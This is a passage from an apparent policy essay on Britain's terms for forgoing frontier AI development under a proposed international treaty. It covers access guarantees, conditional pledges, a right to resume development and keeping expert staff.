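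Allies may build their own system if they doubt a promise of access. The United States stopped deliberately reducing the accuracy of civilian GPS in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington. American officials who want to prevent a similar effort in AI have a good reason to offer Britain firm terms. Britain can use that argument only while it is still free to join such an effort, so it would have to win those terms before it signed.

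Britain could also make its own promise conditional. It could sign for two years at a time and renew only if access had met an agreed standard. It could require the weights and money to arrive before the promise took effect. Other non-frontier states could agree to suspend their promises together if Washington cut off any one of them. A threat by ten countries to start a joint laboratory would be more believable than a threat by Britain alone, though each might be tempted to settle separately with Washington.

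### Would the right to resume be empty?

An automatic right to resume development would be Britain's last protection. If access stopped for more than, say, 90 days, its promise would end without a vote or a long notice period. Safety campaigners would have good reason to object, because a trade dispute could then set off new frontier programmes in several countries at once. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues does the opposite. A state that left would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, which for Britain would include Isambard-AI, during the 12-month notice period. It could also face cyberattacks or military strikes if it then tried to build superintelligence.

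Even a generous right to resume would lose value as British skills declined. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that access breaks down for good, leaving Britain with no other fallback. A new programme with an even chance of success would be worth 50 after costs, so the right to start one would be worth 10 today. If years of inactivity had cut the chance of success to one in ten, the programme would be worth only 2 and the right 0.4.

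Woodward and Rogoyski think that money alone cannot buy the know-how of the frontier laboratories. Britain lost rocket-building know-how when its engineers retired, and AI skills would probably go out of date faster. A British team would also have lost access to the American models that could help it catch up. It would need new chips too, and American export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

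The number of experts Britain would need to keep may be fairly small. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon. He estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. At the average cost of OpenAI's British staff, 150 people would cost about £345 million a year. At the highest salary AISI pays below its most senior level, they would cost less than £22 million, but many would leave for better-paid jobs.

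Staff would also need models to train. Regular work on fallback models would keep their skills fresh, and some could spend time at American laboratories if the agreement allowed it. A low compute limit would therefore leave Britain without fallback models and, over a few years, without the people it would need to resume frontier work. If Britain could win only one of these terms, it should probably choose permission to keep training models just below the frontier over a right to restart from nothing.
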